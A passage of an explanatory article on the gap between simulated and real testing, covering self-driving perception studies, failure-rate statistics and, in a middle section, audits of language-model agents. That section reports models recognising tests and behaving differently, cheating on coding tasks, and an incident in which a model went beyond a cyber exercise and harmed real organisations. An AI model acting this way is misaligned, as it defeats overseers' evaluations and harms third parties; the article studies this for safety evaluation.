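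So the measure can detect when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar test did not work for the other two models. The smaller distance is between two models that both steer by the road. For the picture-only generator, the average distance between real and generated images was almost the same, at 0.00024. The comparison is rough because the frames were different, but it suggests that a typical gap between a photograph and a generated image may be no larger than the effect of retraining.

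Safaei and colleagues also recomputed the distances with a second method of finding decisive pixels. The two methods agreed well for the drivable area, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). For the steering and lane-line models, the choice of method therefore largely determines which images look suspect. For this reason, the team recommends the measure for screening groups of images and does not use it to rank generators. A large distance is a reason to inspect a scene, but a small one removes only one concern about the simulator. The results cover only still images from a single camera and do not cover planning or control. Screening the whole set takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

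Using the measure to improve a generator has had mixed results. In 2025, Safaei and colleagues adjusted a generator's settings to reduce the distance and reported an improvement. In the later study they retrained the generators' weights, and none of the guided versions was significantly better than the unguided one. The two studies also used different test procedures, so the cause of the different results is unclear.

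*C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to show which objects gain or lose influence in synthetic images. It compared photographs directly with Virtual KITTI's own images and found that buildings mattered less to the drivable-area and lane-line models in the synthetic versions. In the images from the ten diffusion models, the clearest losses were for poles, traffic lights, vegetation and terrain. A list of things to fix may therefore apply to only one generator. Small objects are also hard to assess because each grid cell covers about 78 by 24 pixels of the original photograph, and a distant wheelchair would fill only part of one.

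The larger problem for corner cases is that the comparison needs a matching real image. If a tester adds a wheelchair to a photograph of a street, the original has no wheelchair, so the evidence should differ between the two images. Safaei and colleagues suggest checking instead that the evidence stays stable as the tester varies the scene, or stays within the range seen in real images. Neither check shows that the model would react the same way to a real wheelchair.

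### What thousands of ordinary photographs showed

Researchers in image classification had already argued about whether synthetic tests predict real performance. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 models trained for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared the models' performance on images with artificial damage, such as added blur, noise or fog, to their performance on new, unaltered photographs that other teams had collected in different ways.

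A model that is better overall tends to do better on every test, which can make a synthetic test look more useful than it is. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the altered or new images, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard score achieve on those images. If models that score 80 percent on the standard test usually score 68 percent on the new photographs, a model that scores 80 percent on the standard test and 70 percent on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 2 points.

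Effective robustness to the damaged images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet test with new photographs. For adversarial changes, which an algorithm designs to fool the model, the correlation was −0.05. The standard test score predicted ordinary models' accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly, so a developer choosing between two of these models would have learned little extra from testing them on synthetically damaged images.

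These results are averages over many kinds of damage. Taori and colleagues found that some kinds, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance on new photographs better than others, but training on them did not make models much more robust to those photographs. The new photographs differed from the old ones in many ways at once, and most were not blurred or foggy. Performance in synthetic fog could therefore predict performance in real fog even if it did not predict performance on these photographs.

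Hendrycks and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using 1,000 real photographs they found on Flickr by searching for object names together with the word "blurry". Every technique that had helped models with synthetic damage also helped with these photographs. The same did not hold for other changes. A network trained on images of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico misclassified 27.2 percent of new images from those countries and 56.7 percent of images from France. The best of four techniques for varying the training images reduced the French figure only to 55.4 percent. None of the techniques helped much with clothes that were partly hidden or photographed from a new angle.

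The two studies' findings conflict less than they appear to, because synthetic damage can stand in for real damage of the same kind but reveals little about unfamiliar designs, places or viewpoints. A tester who adds synthetic blur to pictures of wheelchairs may learn how blur affects a detector, but won't find out whether it recognises a wheelchair model sold only in another country.

Later work on street scenes supports the narrower use. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. They compared results on synthetically corrupted images with results on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in bad weather and poor light, and found a strong correlation in average performance. This is good evidence that the ranking of models carries over. Some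 of the correlation may reflect better models doing better everywhere, the effect that Taori and colleagues corrected for. A correlation between averages can't show whether the models fail on the same streets or miss the same pedestrians.

### Rain, night and fog

*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, shows that a simulator can indicate roughly the right size for a problem but the wrong cause. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues filmed a junction in Eindhoven by day and at night, in dry weather and in rain, and labelled the vehicles in 60 frames for each condition. They then rebuilt the junction in a game engine and generated 1,000 frames for each condition, with street lamps, headlights, wet-road reflections and motion blur.

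The team tested a small and a large version of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds, locates and classifies the vehicles.

| Condition | Large model, real | Large model, simulated | Small model, real | Small model, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
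| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The ranking of the two models carried over to real images, but their absolute accuracy did not. The large model scored higher in every condition, though its lead was larger in simulation. Every simulated score was lower than the real one, and all these differences were statistically significant.

For the large model, the score fell by 0.18 between a dry day and a rainy night in reality, and by 0.14 in simulation. In the real frames, darkness alone lowered the score by only 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by a further 0.15. In simulation, darkness lowered it by 0.17, and adding rain raised it slightly. A tester who compared only the dry day with the rainy night would miss this difference and conclude that the simulator worked well. An engineer who relied on the simulator would work on night vision and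 ignore rain. Each real condition came from a single 15-minute video, so the particular vehicles passing by may explain part of the difference.

Some errors occurred in both the real video and the simulation. For example, the detectors sometimes labelled vehicles in the top corners of the frame as aeroplanes. They also missed many distant cars in the simulated night scenes, more often than in the real ones. The real daytime frames contained cyclists, pedestrians and other clutter that the simulation left out, which probably gave the detectors more chances to report vehicles that weren't there.

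Fokkinga and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison between SHIFT, a large synthetic driving dataset, and real driving images from BDD100K. Detection scores fell in similar ways as conditions changed, but detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images and in clear weather in the synthetic ones. Synthetic scores were also slightly higher, the opposite of the Eindhoven result, so a tester can't assume that simulation is always harder or apply a fixed correction.

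For fog, Agnihotri and colleagues' work supports comparing models by their average scores in bad conditions, but gives less reason to trust a particular accuracy figure or the location of a failure. The large stop-sign study described earlier, in which fog and low light hurt performance most, doesn't establish whether its fog results carry over to real images. Vassilev and colleagues ran about 2,000 simulated scenarios and checked them against two real drives, both with a person partly hiding the sign, and they report no real drive in fog or at night.

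The two drives do support another of their findings, that a partly hidden sign can delay or interrupt detection. At 10 miles per hour, the average confidence of the five models passed the required level of 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign, then dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres before recovering. At 25 miles per hour, it stayed near zero until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 metres. Similar drops and delays had appeared in simulation. The agreement is only qualitative, because the team did not simulate each drive and compare the distances. Vassilev and colleagues add that CARLA simplifies weather effects and leaves out the motion blur that real cameras produce at higher speeds.

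### Rendered vehicles and unusual obstacles

Fokkinga and colleagues also ran the two detectors on KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, which replaces KITTI's photographed vehicles with rendered ones at the same positions. The large model again beat the small one in all five scenes, real and virtual. The easiest and hardest scenes were the same in both versions, but the order of the three middle scenes changed. The large model scored 0.86 on the photographs and 0.88 on the rendered images of a forest road, and 0.50 on both versions of a busy junction. But on a crowded street, it scored 0.75 on the photographs and 0.63 on the rendered images.

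Part of the gap in the crowded street came from differences in labelling. People labelled 2,898 vehicles in the photographs, while the game engine labelled 5,327 in the rendered images, including many that were almost completely hidden. Finding a mostly hidden car in a photograph could count as a false detection because nobody had labelled it, while overlooking the same car in the rendered image counted as a miss. The large model had 3,028 false detections and 345 misses on the photographs, against 913 and 1,681 on the rendered images. Until both sets follow the same labelling rule, we can't tell from these counts whether the failures occur in the same places.

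The virtual scenes were also missing some objects. In one frame of the forest road, the photograph shows at least five cars and the rendered image shows three. Anyone using paired images to judge a simulator should check for such differences first, or they will attribute the effects of a missing object to the rendering.

Simulation is meant to reduce the need for labelled photographs, so Fokkinga and colleagues looked for a check that works without labels. They plotted the detector's confidence against the vertical position of each detected vehicle, which roughly indicates its distance, and compared the curves for real and simulated images. Most of the curves differed, and they concluded that they had not yet found a way to validate a simulation without real datasets. Even matching curves would be weak evidence, because a detector can be equally confident about correct and incorrect detections.

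Cars are also a favourable case, because detectors train on very many of them. In the Eindhoven simulation, the detectors often missed the rendered trucks or labelled them as cars, and the results came closer to the real ones when the researchers counted only cars. None of these comparisons includes a wheelchair or a load fallen from a lorry, so they don't test whether accuracy, ranking or failure locations carry over for unusual obstacles.

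A team can test this fairly cheaply on a closed street. It photographs the empty road, then photographs a wheelchair at each of, say, 50 positions. It then pastes or renders the same wheelchair into the empty photograph at the same positions. The background is identical in both sets, so differences in the detector's results must come from the object, its edges, its shadow or a change in the light between shots.

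The team should also cut the real wheelchair out of each photograph and paste it back into the empty scene. If the detector's result changes, the pasting is the cause. This check is especially important for software that flags any object it doesn't recognise, because it may be detecting the pasted wheelchair's unnaturally sharp outline and could find every pasted wheelchair but still miss real ones. Testing several different wheelchairs is better than testing one in many positions, since 50 pictures of a single chair reveal little about how the detector handles another design.

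## Checking whether a language-model agent treats a simulated case differently

Developers of language-model agents also need cases that are too rare or dangerous to collect. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as commands that read or delete files. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might be able to delete a folder that holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records. A tester can easily simulate this situation because nearly all of the agent's input is text, which a second language model can write.

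To use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a tester writes a seed instruction, which describes the situation and the behaviour to look for. A model called the auditor then writes the standing instructions for the target (the model under test), defines its tools and plays the user. There is no disk, so when the target asks for a list of files or deletes a folder, the auditor invents the list or the confirmation. Afterwards, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception or drastic action that nobody requested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seed instructions. Anthropic ran each one with two different auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target.

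The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, for example if the target refuses to continue. Suppose the target remarks on the first attempt that the folder looks like a trap, but makes no such remark on the second. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three figures: the result on the last attempt (here 0), on any attempt (1) and averaged over attempts (one half). Reporting only the last attempt would make the scenario look more convincing than it was.

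Judges can also mislabel transcripts. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The team read a subset of the transcripts that their judge had flagged as sabotage, and all of them were false positives.

### Clues that a case is artificial

A language-model agent can recognise that a case is simulated and act more carefully than it would in real use. This adds a form of the sim-to-real gap that vehicle tests mostly lack, because a perception model may react to rendering artefacts but doesn't infer from them that it is in a simulator and change how it drives.

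Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of an agent's suspicion that a case is simulated. One is the environment, such as a file listing in which every file has the same date. The other is the task itself, such as one that lets the agent delete a hospital's only records. Testers can fix the environment, but they can't make the task ordinary without changing the case. Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task does little harm to the comparison with real use if the same tasks occur there, because the model would be similarly suspicious.

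Recent models very often consider that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, the figures with reasoning switched on were 17.1 percent for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5, but the scenarios differed, so these figures don't measure a trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety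 tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months.

### Mentioning a test, believing in it and acting on it

The 96 percent figure counts cases in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. It doesn't show how often the model was convinced or then acted differently.

Mentions of being tested are the easiest sign to count, because a judge can search the model's reasoning and answers for them. The count needs to be compared with a baseline from real use, because models sometimes suspect a test there too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a language model called Beam mentioned testing about as often in the safety evaluations as in ordinary traffic, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The report adds that a model's failure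 to mention testing is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

Belief is harder to measure, so researchers use substitutes, such as asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model that answers correctly when asked may never have considered the question while working. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the ability to answer correctly as close to an upper bound on awareness, and unprompted mentions of being tested as a lower bound.

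The other substitute is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for six models with public weights. The best probe for each model could tell a random test prompt from a random deployment prompt in more than 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a probe may respond to a feature such as an exam-style format even when the model has inferred nothing from it.

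Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge using evidence from the model's internal activity concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A choice shaped by suspicion could be safer or riskier than the model's usual behaviour.

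An experiment can measure how knowledge of a test affects a model's behavior by running the same case twice and changing only what the model knows about the test. Published results differ. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents at OpenAI respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong.

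In *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced bias in almost all the models tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a coding task with an obvious way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

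The wording may explain part of the disagreement. Both of these notes said that the test concerned behaviour, which hints at the objective, whereas a bare statement that the agent is being evaluated does not. A null result is also ambiguous, because the agent may behave the same way whether it believes it is being tested or not, or it may have assumed from the start that it was being tested, so that the note added no information.

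### Making scenarios harder to recognise

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions before the result reaches the target, and sends the action back for a rewrite if something looks implausible. Staff also edited the seed instructions by hand, adding details such as specific names and places. Together, these changes reduced mentions of testing by a median of 47.3 percent on Claude models, compared with 37.2 percent for the classifier alone and 21.7 percent for the edits alone.

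The more realistic scenarios hid the opportunity for misbehaviour among ordinary content, and some targets missed it. In the disk example, the agent might free enough space without opening the hospital folder. The log would show a pass, as it would if the wheelchair stayed hidden behind the van, so the tester should check that the agent encountered the hazard.

Mentions of being tested can fall simply because a model says less, so several teams also measure the realism win rate. A judge model sees one simulated and one real transcript and picks the more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their audits looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring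 of a task instead of doing it. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, which is some evidence that models recognising the simulation had not been distorting this result, although the judge could still usually spot the simulated transcript.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two other methods, critique refinement and DISH. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each action, a copy of the target criticises them, and the auditor continues with the one that looks most like real use. DISH runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real coding work, with the same instructions and tool definitions. The table gives realism win rates in percent. The DISH tests used only coding scenarios, so their starting points differ.

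| Target | Petri | With critique refinement | Petri, coding only | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Every target still recognised most of the audits. Copies of the same model chose the drafts and judged the result, so some of the gain from critique refinement may come from fitting the scenario to how that model judges. But mentions of testing also fell, which suggests that the improvement is at least partly real.

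Critique refinement also changed which failures appeared. Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work, which it had refused when the harm was explicit. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, because the realistic scenarios seldom provoked them. These changes don't isolate the effect of the models' beliefs about whether a scenario was real, because the refined scenarios were also longer and more gradual, and some had drifted from the seed instruction.

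Souly and colleagues separated the task from the environment more cleanly. They summarised real coding sessions by UK AISI staff, ran the same tasks in their own simulated environment, built on Petri, and asked models to tell the two apart. The best model was right 62 percent of the time. When the team ran its sabotage scenarios in the same environment, all the models tested could still distinguish them from real sessions, so the remaining clues were probably mostly in the task.

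### Tests rebuilt from real use

Another approach starts with what users have already asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used graders to count the misbehaviour in these replies and forecast how often it would occur after release. Once the model was released, they applied the same graders to real traffic to check the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

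GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts, labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from conventional tests as evaluations, but 5.38 percent of those from real traffic. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rebuilt conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst error was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which the team predicted would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations but found 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the rebuilt environment and the real one, so a test can give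 the wrong answer even if it looks real to the model.

Sessions with tool-using agents are harder to simulate because the simulation must also reproduce whatever the agent's commands act on, such as a file to be deleted. The team used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had only the basic set-up, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs. When it had the original session, the matching codebase, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

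Rebuilt conversations mostly contain ordinary requests, so they are a poor source of corner cases. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would have only about a one in ten chance of containing it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a compromise in which the audit continues a real agent session. A tester could take a genuine disk clean-up and introduce the hospital folder near the end. To test whether the added part makes the session less realistic, the study compares each continuation's win rate with that of its source session, since some real sessions already look artificial. A third of the real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify the audit.

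### What a failure or a pass supports

An incident in July 2026 shows why testers shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the agent wrote that the situation was only a simulation. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

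Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such failures as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that deletes the hospital records because it thinks they are fake may also mistake real records for fake ones and delete them.

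An agent may fail a test in a way that it would not fail in real use. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test measured. For example, an agent might work around a permission error because it thinks the test measures persistence, when in real use it would stop and ask. The failure still shows that the agent can behave this way, but the test may overstate how often it does.

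Test recognition weakens a pass more than a failure, because it can produce false confidence. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator, warns that a system that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless in evaluations and behave differently after release. According to a passage Ivanov quotes from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in an early version of the model, but the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo drew little from the result.

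Suppose an agent passes all 100 runs of the disk scenario but raises the possibility of a test in 96 of them. The four passes without voiced suspicion are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53 percent, and the agent may have suspected a test in those runs too without saying so. The other 96 passes are stronger evidence if the tester can show that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on whether it believes it is being tested, for example by repeating the runs with different statements about the scenario's purpose and in a more realistic environment. The contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that testers need to repeat this check for each new version.

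## Estimating a real failure rate from simulated failures

Testers fill simulations with difficult cases, such as low sun and half-hidden wheelchairs, because these reveal faults. The simulated failure rate therefore depends largely on how many such cases they include, and a car that fails 5 percent of its simulated crossings may fail a different share of real ones. Most of the tools that Zhong and colleagues tabulate search for more failures, or worse ones, and only a few estimate a rate. To estimate a real rate from simulated failures, a tester has to correct for how often each situation occurs in real traffic and how often the simulator wrongly reports a pass or a failure.

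### Weighting failures by exposure

Suppose a tester sorts all encounters with wheelchair users into situations that don't overlap. The failure rate per encounter is then

$$R = \sum_s e_s f_s$$

where $e_s$ is the exposure, here the share of real encounters that belong to situation $s$, and $f_s$ is the probability that the car fails in that situation.

For example, a team simulates 10,000 crossings. In half of them, a wheelchair user comes out from behind a parked van in low sun, which happens in one of every 10,000 real encounters. The other half are ordinary crossings. The car fails 500 of the difficult crossings and none of the ordinary ones, so the raw share of failures is 5 percent. Its failure rate on the difficult crossings is 0.1, and their exposure is 0.0001. The estimated real failure rate is therefore 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 encounters, which is 1/5,000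 of the raw share.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to each run, which also works when the cases don't fall into neat groups. If case $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real operation and the generator produces it with probability $q(x)$, each failure counts with the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in run $i$ and 0 if it passes. In the example, a difficult crossing has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights of the 500 failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives 0.00001 again.

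This can save a lot of simulation. With plain random sampling, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{nR}$, so it grows as failures become rarer. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) gives this formula for a different kind of rare event. In the example, 10,000 randomly drawn encounters would contain 0.1 failures on average, and the team would need about 50 million encounters to see 500 failures.

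However, the estimate depends heavily on there being no failures in ordinary crossings, which have a weight of about 2. A single failure there would have added 0.0002 to the estimate, making it 21 times as high. With 95 percent confidence, 5,000 clean runs rule out only a failure rate in ordinary crossings above about 0.0006, which is 60 times the estimate. The team would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that ordinary crossings contribute less than 0.00001. The total is therefore poorly estimated, even though the 10,000 runs give a precise figure for the difficult crossings.

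The generator must also have some chance of producing every situation in which the system can fail. The sum leaves out any situation that nobody thought of, so the estimate is too low by the amount that situation adds to the real failure rate.

An error in exposure changes the estimated real failure rate by the same factor. If the van and low sun occur together in one encounter in 2,000 rather than one in 10,000, the real rate is 0.00005, five times the estimate. More simulation would not reveal the mistake. The 500 failures in 5,000 runs put $f_s$ between about 9.2 and 10.8 percent, so the reported interval for the real rate would be narrow but centred on the wrong number.

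Exposure is hardest to measure for the rarest situations. If a team finds the van-and-sun combination 10 times in 100,000 recorded encounters, the true frequency could be between about 5 and 18 per 100,000. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses a related problem in simulated traffic. The drivers behave realistically, but dangerous events may not occur at their real rates because the recordings contain so few of them. The method adjusts the probability of each kind of human error until each type of crash occurs about as often in simulation as in real crash statistics.

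This replaces a quantity that is hard to observe with one that police and insurers already count. It assumes the crash rate is proportional to the probability of each error. That is reasonable when one error is enough to cause a crash, but if a crash takes two errors at once, doubling both probabilities would quadruple the rate. Several combinations of errors may also fit the same crash statistics, and a new driving system may react differently to each combination.

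### Importance sampling in traffic

A weight is easy to calculate for a crossing with three parameters, but much harder to keep under control for a drive through traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, let each simulated vehicle choose between 33 manoeuvres ten times a second. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for all these choices:

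$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{t} \frac{p(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the traffic at time $t$ and $u_t$ the manoeuvres that the other vehicles choose. If a tester makes every choice slightly more aggressive, the weights become useless. With 200 ratios that are each either 0.9 or 1.1, the product can be anything from less than a billionth to almost 200 million, and a few drives with huge weights can determine the whole estimate.

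Feng and colleagues therefore leave nearly all the choices at their natural probabilities, where the ratio is 1. A neural network raises the probability of a dangerous move only at selected moments, and only for one selected vehicle. Suppose a car's natural probability of cutting in is 0.001 and the network raises it to 0.1. The drive's weight is then multiplied by 0.01 if the car cuts in and by 1.11 if it doesn't.

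The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward designed to make the final estimate as precise as possible. Crashes are so rare that almost all the training data carry no useful information, so the team discarded the time steps at which the other vehicles' choices could hardly affect the risk of a crash. Training made no progress without this filtering, which removed 99.3 percent of the time steps in an experiment on generating corner cases.

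An early version of the network underestimated crash rates. It was trained only on drives produced by its own current strategy, and a network trained this way can raise its reward by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging strategy.

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway in each test. It crashed in 3.21 out of every 1,000 tests with adversarial traffic, but only 1.58 out of every 10 million with normal simulated traffic, so the raw adversarial rate was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the two rates agreed to within the precision of the tests. To estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, the team needed an average of 91,000 adversarial tests, compared with 190 million normal ones, which makes the method about 2,100 times faster. In other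 simulated highway tests, with two or three lanes and trips of up to 25 kilometres, it was about 940 to 2,300 times faster.

The normal tests used as the benchmark contained only about 37 crashes, a figure calculated by multiplying the number of tests by the crash rate. That is enough to check the total but leaves few for checking each type of crash separately.

The team then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-kilometre highway loop and an urban test track in Michigan. All the other traffic was virtual. The driving software received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the car did not have to detect them with its own sensors. The experiment therefore tested planning and control, but not whether the car would have noticed another vehicle in time.

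The estimates reached the same 30 percent precision after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 on the urban track. The team estimates that normal traffic would require more than 20 million tests on each track, which makes the method about 100,000 times faster. This larger speed-up does not apply to the realistic traffic model used in the simulations. The team used a simpler model for the track tests because the realistic one would still have required about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group.

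Feng and colleagues describe the method as unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same crash rate as their normal simulated traffic. They built that traffic from large sets of recorded driving and treat it as representative of real roads. If the simulated drivers cut in front of other vehicles half as often as real drivers do, the accelerated tests will have the same error. The tests varied only the roads and the movements of other vehicles, so the crash rates don't reflect the effects of fog or low sun.

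Similar sampling methods now work on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based sampler on a self-driving truck system, and found failures that plain random simulation had missed. These failures are evidence that the system has faults, but to estimate a failure rate from them, the tester must also know how likely the sampler was to generate each one and how likely each is on the road.

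### Adding the sim-to-real gap

Exposure weighting gives the failure rate that the car would have if every simulated verdict were correct. To allow for wrong verdicts, let $a$ be the share of cases that fail in simulation, $t$ the probability that a simulated failure also fails in reality, and $m$ the probability that a simulated pass fails in reality. The real failure share is

$$r = a\,t + (1-a)\,m$$

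The hesitating-pedestrian study by Fremont and colleagues supplies all three: 2 percent of the simulated tests, five of eight track runs of simulated failures and one of 15 track runs of simulated passes were unsafe. This gives

$$0.02 \times \tfrac{5}{8} + 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{15} = 0.0125 + 0.0653 \approx 0.078$$

or 7.8 percent, almost four times the simulated figure. False confidence accounts for 84 percent of the total, because its probability applies to the 98 percent of cases that passed. If every simulated failure had been a false alarm, the total would have dropped by only 1.25 percentage points. But each extra percentage point of false confidence adds almost a full point.

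Most of the uncertainty also comes from the simulated passes. Varying the unsafe share of simulated failures across its exact interval, about 24 to 92 percent, moves the total only between 7.0 and 8.4 percent. Varying the unsafe share of simulated passes across its interval, 0.2 to 32 percent, moves the total between about 1.4 and 33 percent. Additional track runs of simulated passes would therefore narrow the estimate far more than additional runs of simulated failures.

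The 7.8 percent is only an illustration, because the team picked the track cases by hand, and ten of the 15 runs, including the unsafe one, came from marginal passes. Suppose, for example, that only 5 percent of all simulated passes were marginal. If one in ten marginal passes and no comfortable ones fail in reality, the total failure rate falls to 1.7 percent. But only five runs tested comfortable passes, and five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. A better design would test many more of the comfortable passes, though the tester would still have to weight all the cases by how real pedestrians behave.

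### Correcting a simulated average with paired tests

Prediction-powered inference is a general statistical method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain. For example, astronomers can use it to estimate the share of spiral galaxies when people have labelled only a few images and a computer model has labelled the rest. In safety testing, the real tests are the trusted measurements and the simulation results are the predictions.

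Let $Y_i$ be the real result of case $i$ and $f_i$ its simulated result, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The tester has $n$ paired cases and $N$ additional simulations, and estimates the real failure rate as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The first term is the simulated failure rate. The second is the average difference between reality and simulation on the pairs, which corrects the simulator's bias. If all the cases are random draws from real operation, the estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is. A poor simulator makes it less precise, as the variance shows:

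$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n}$$

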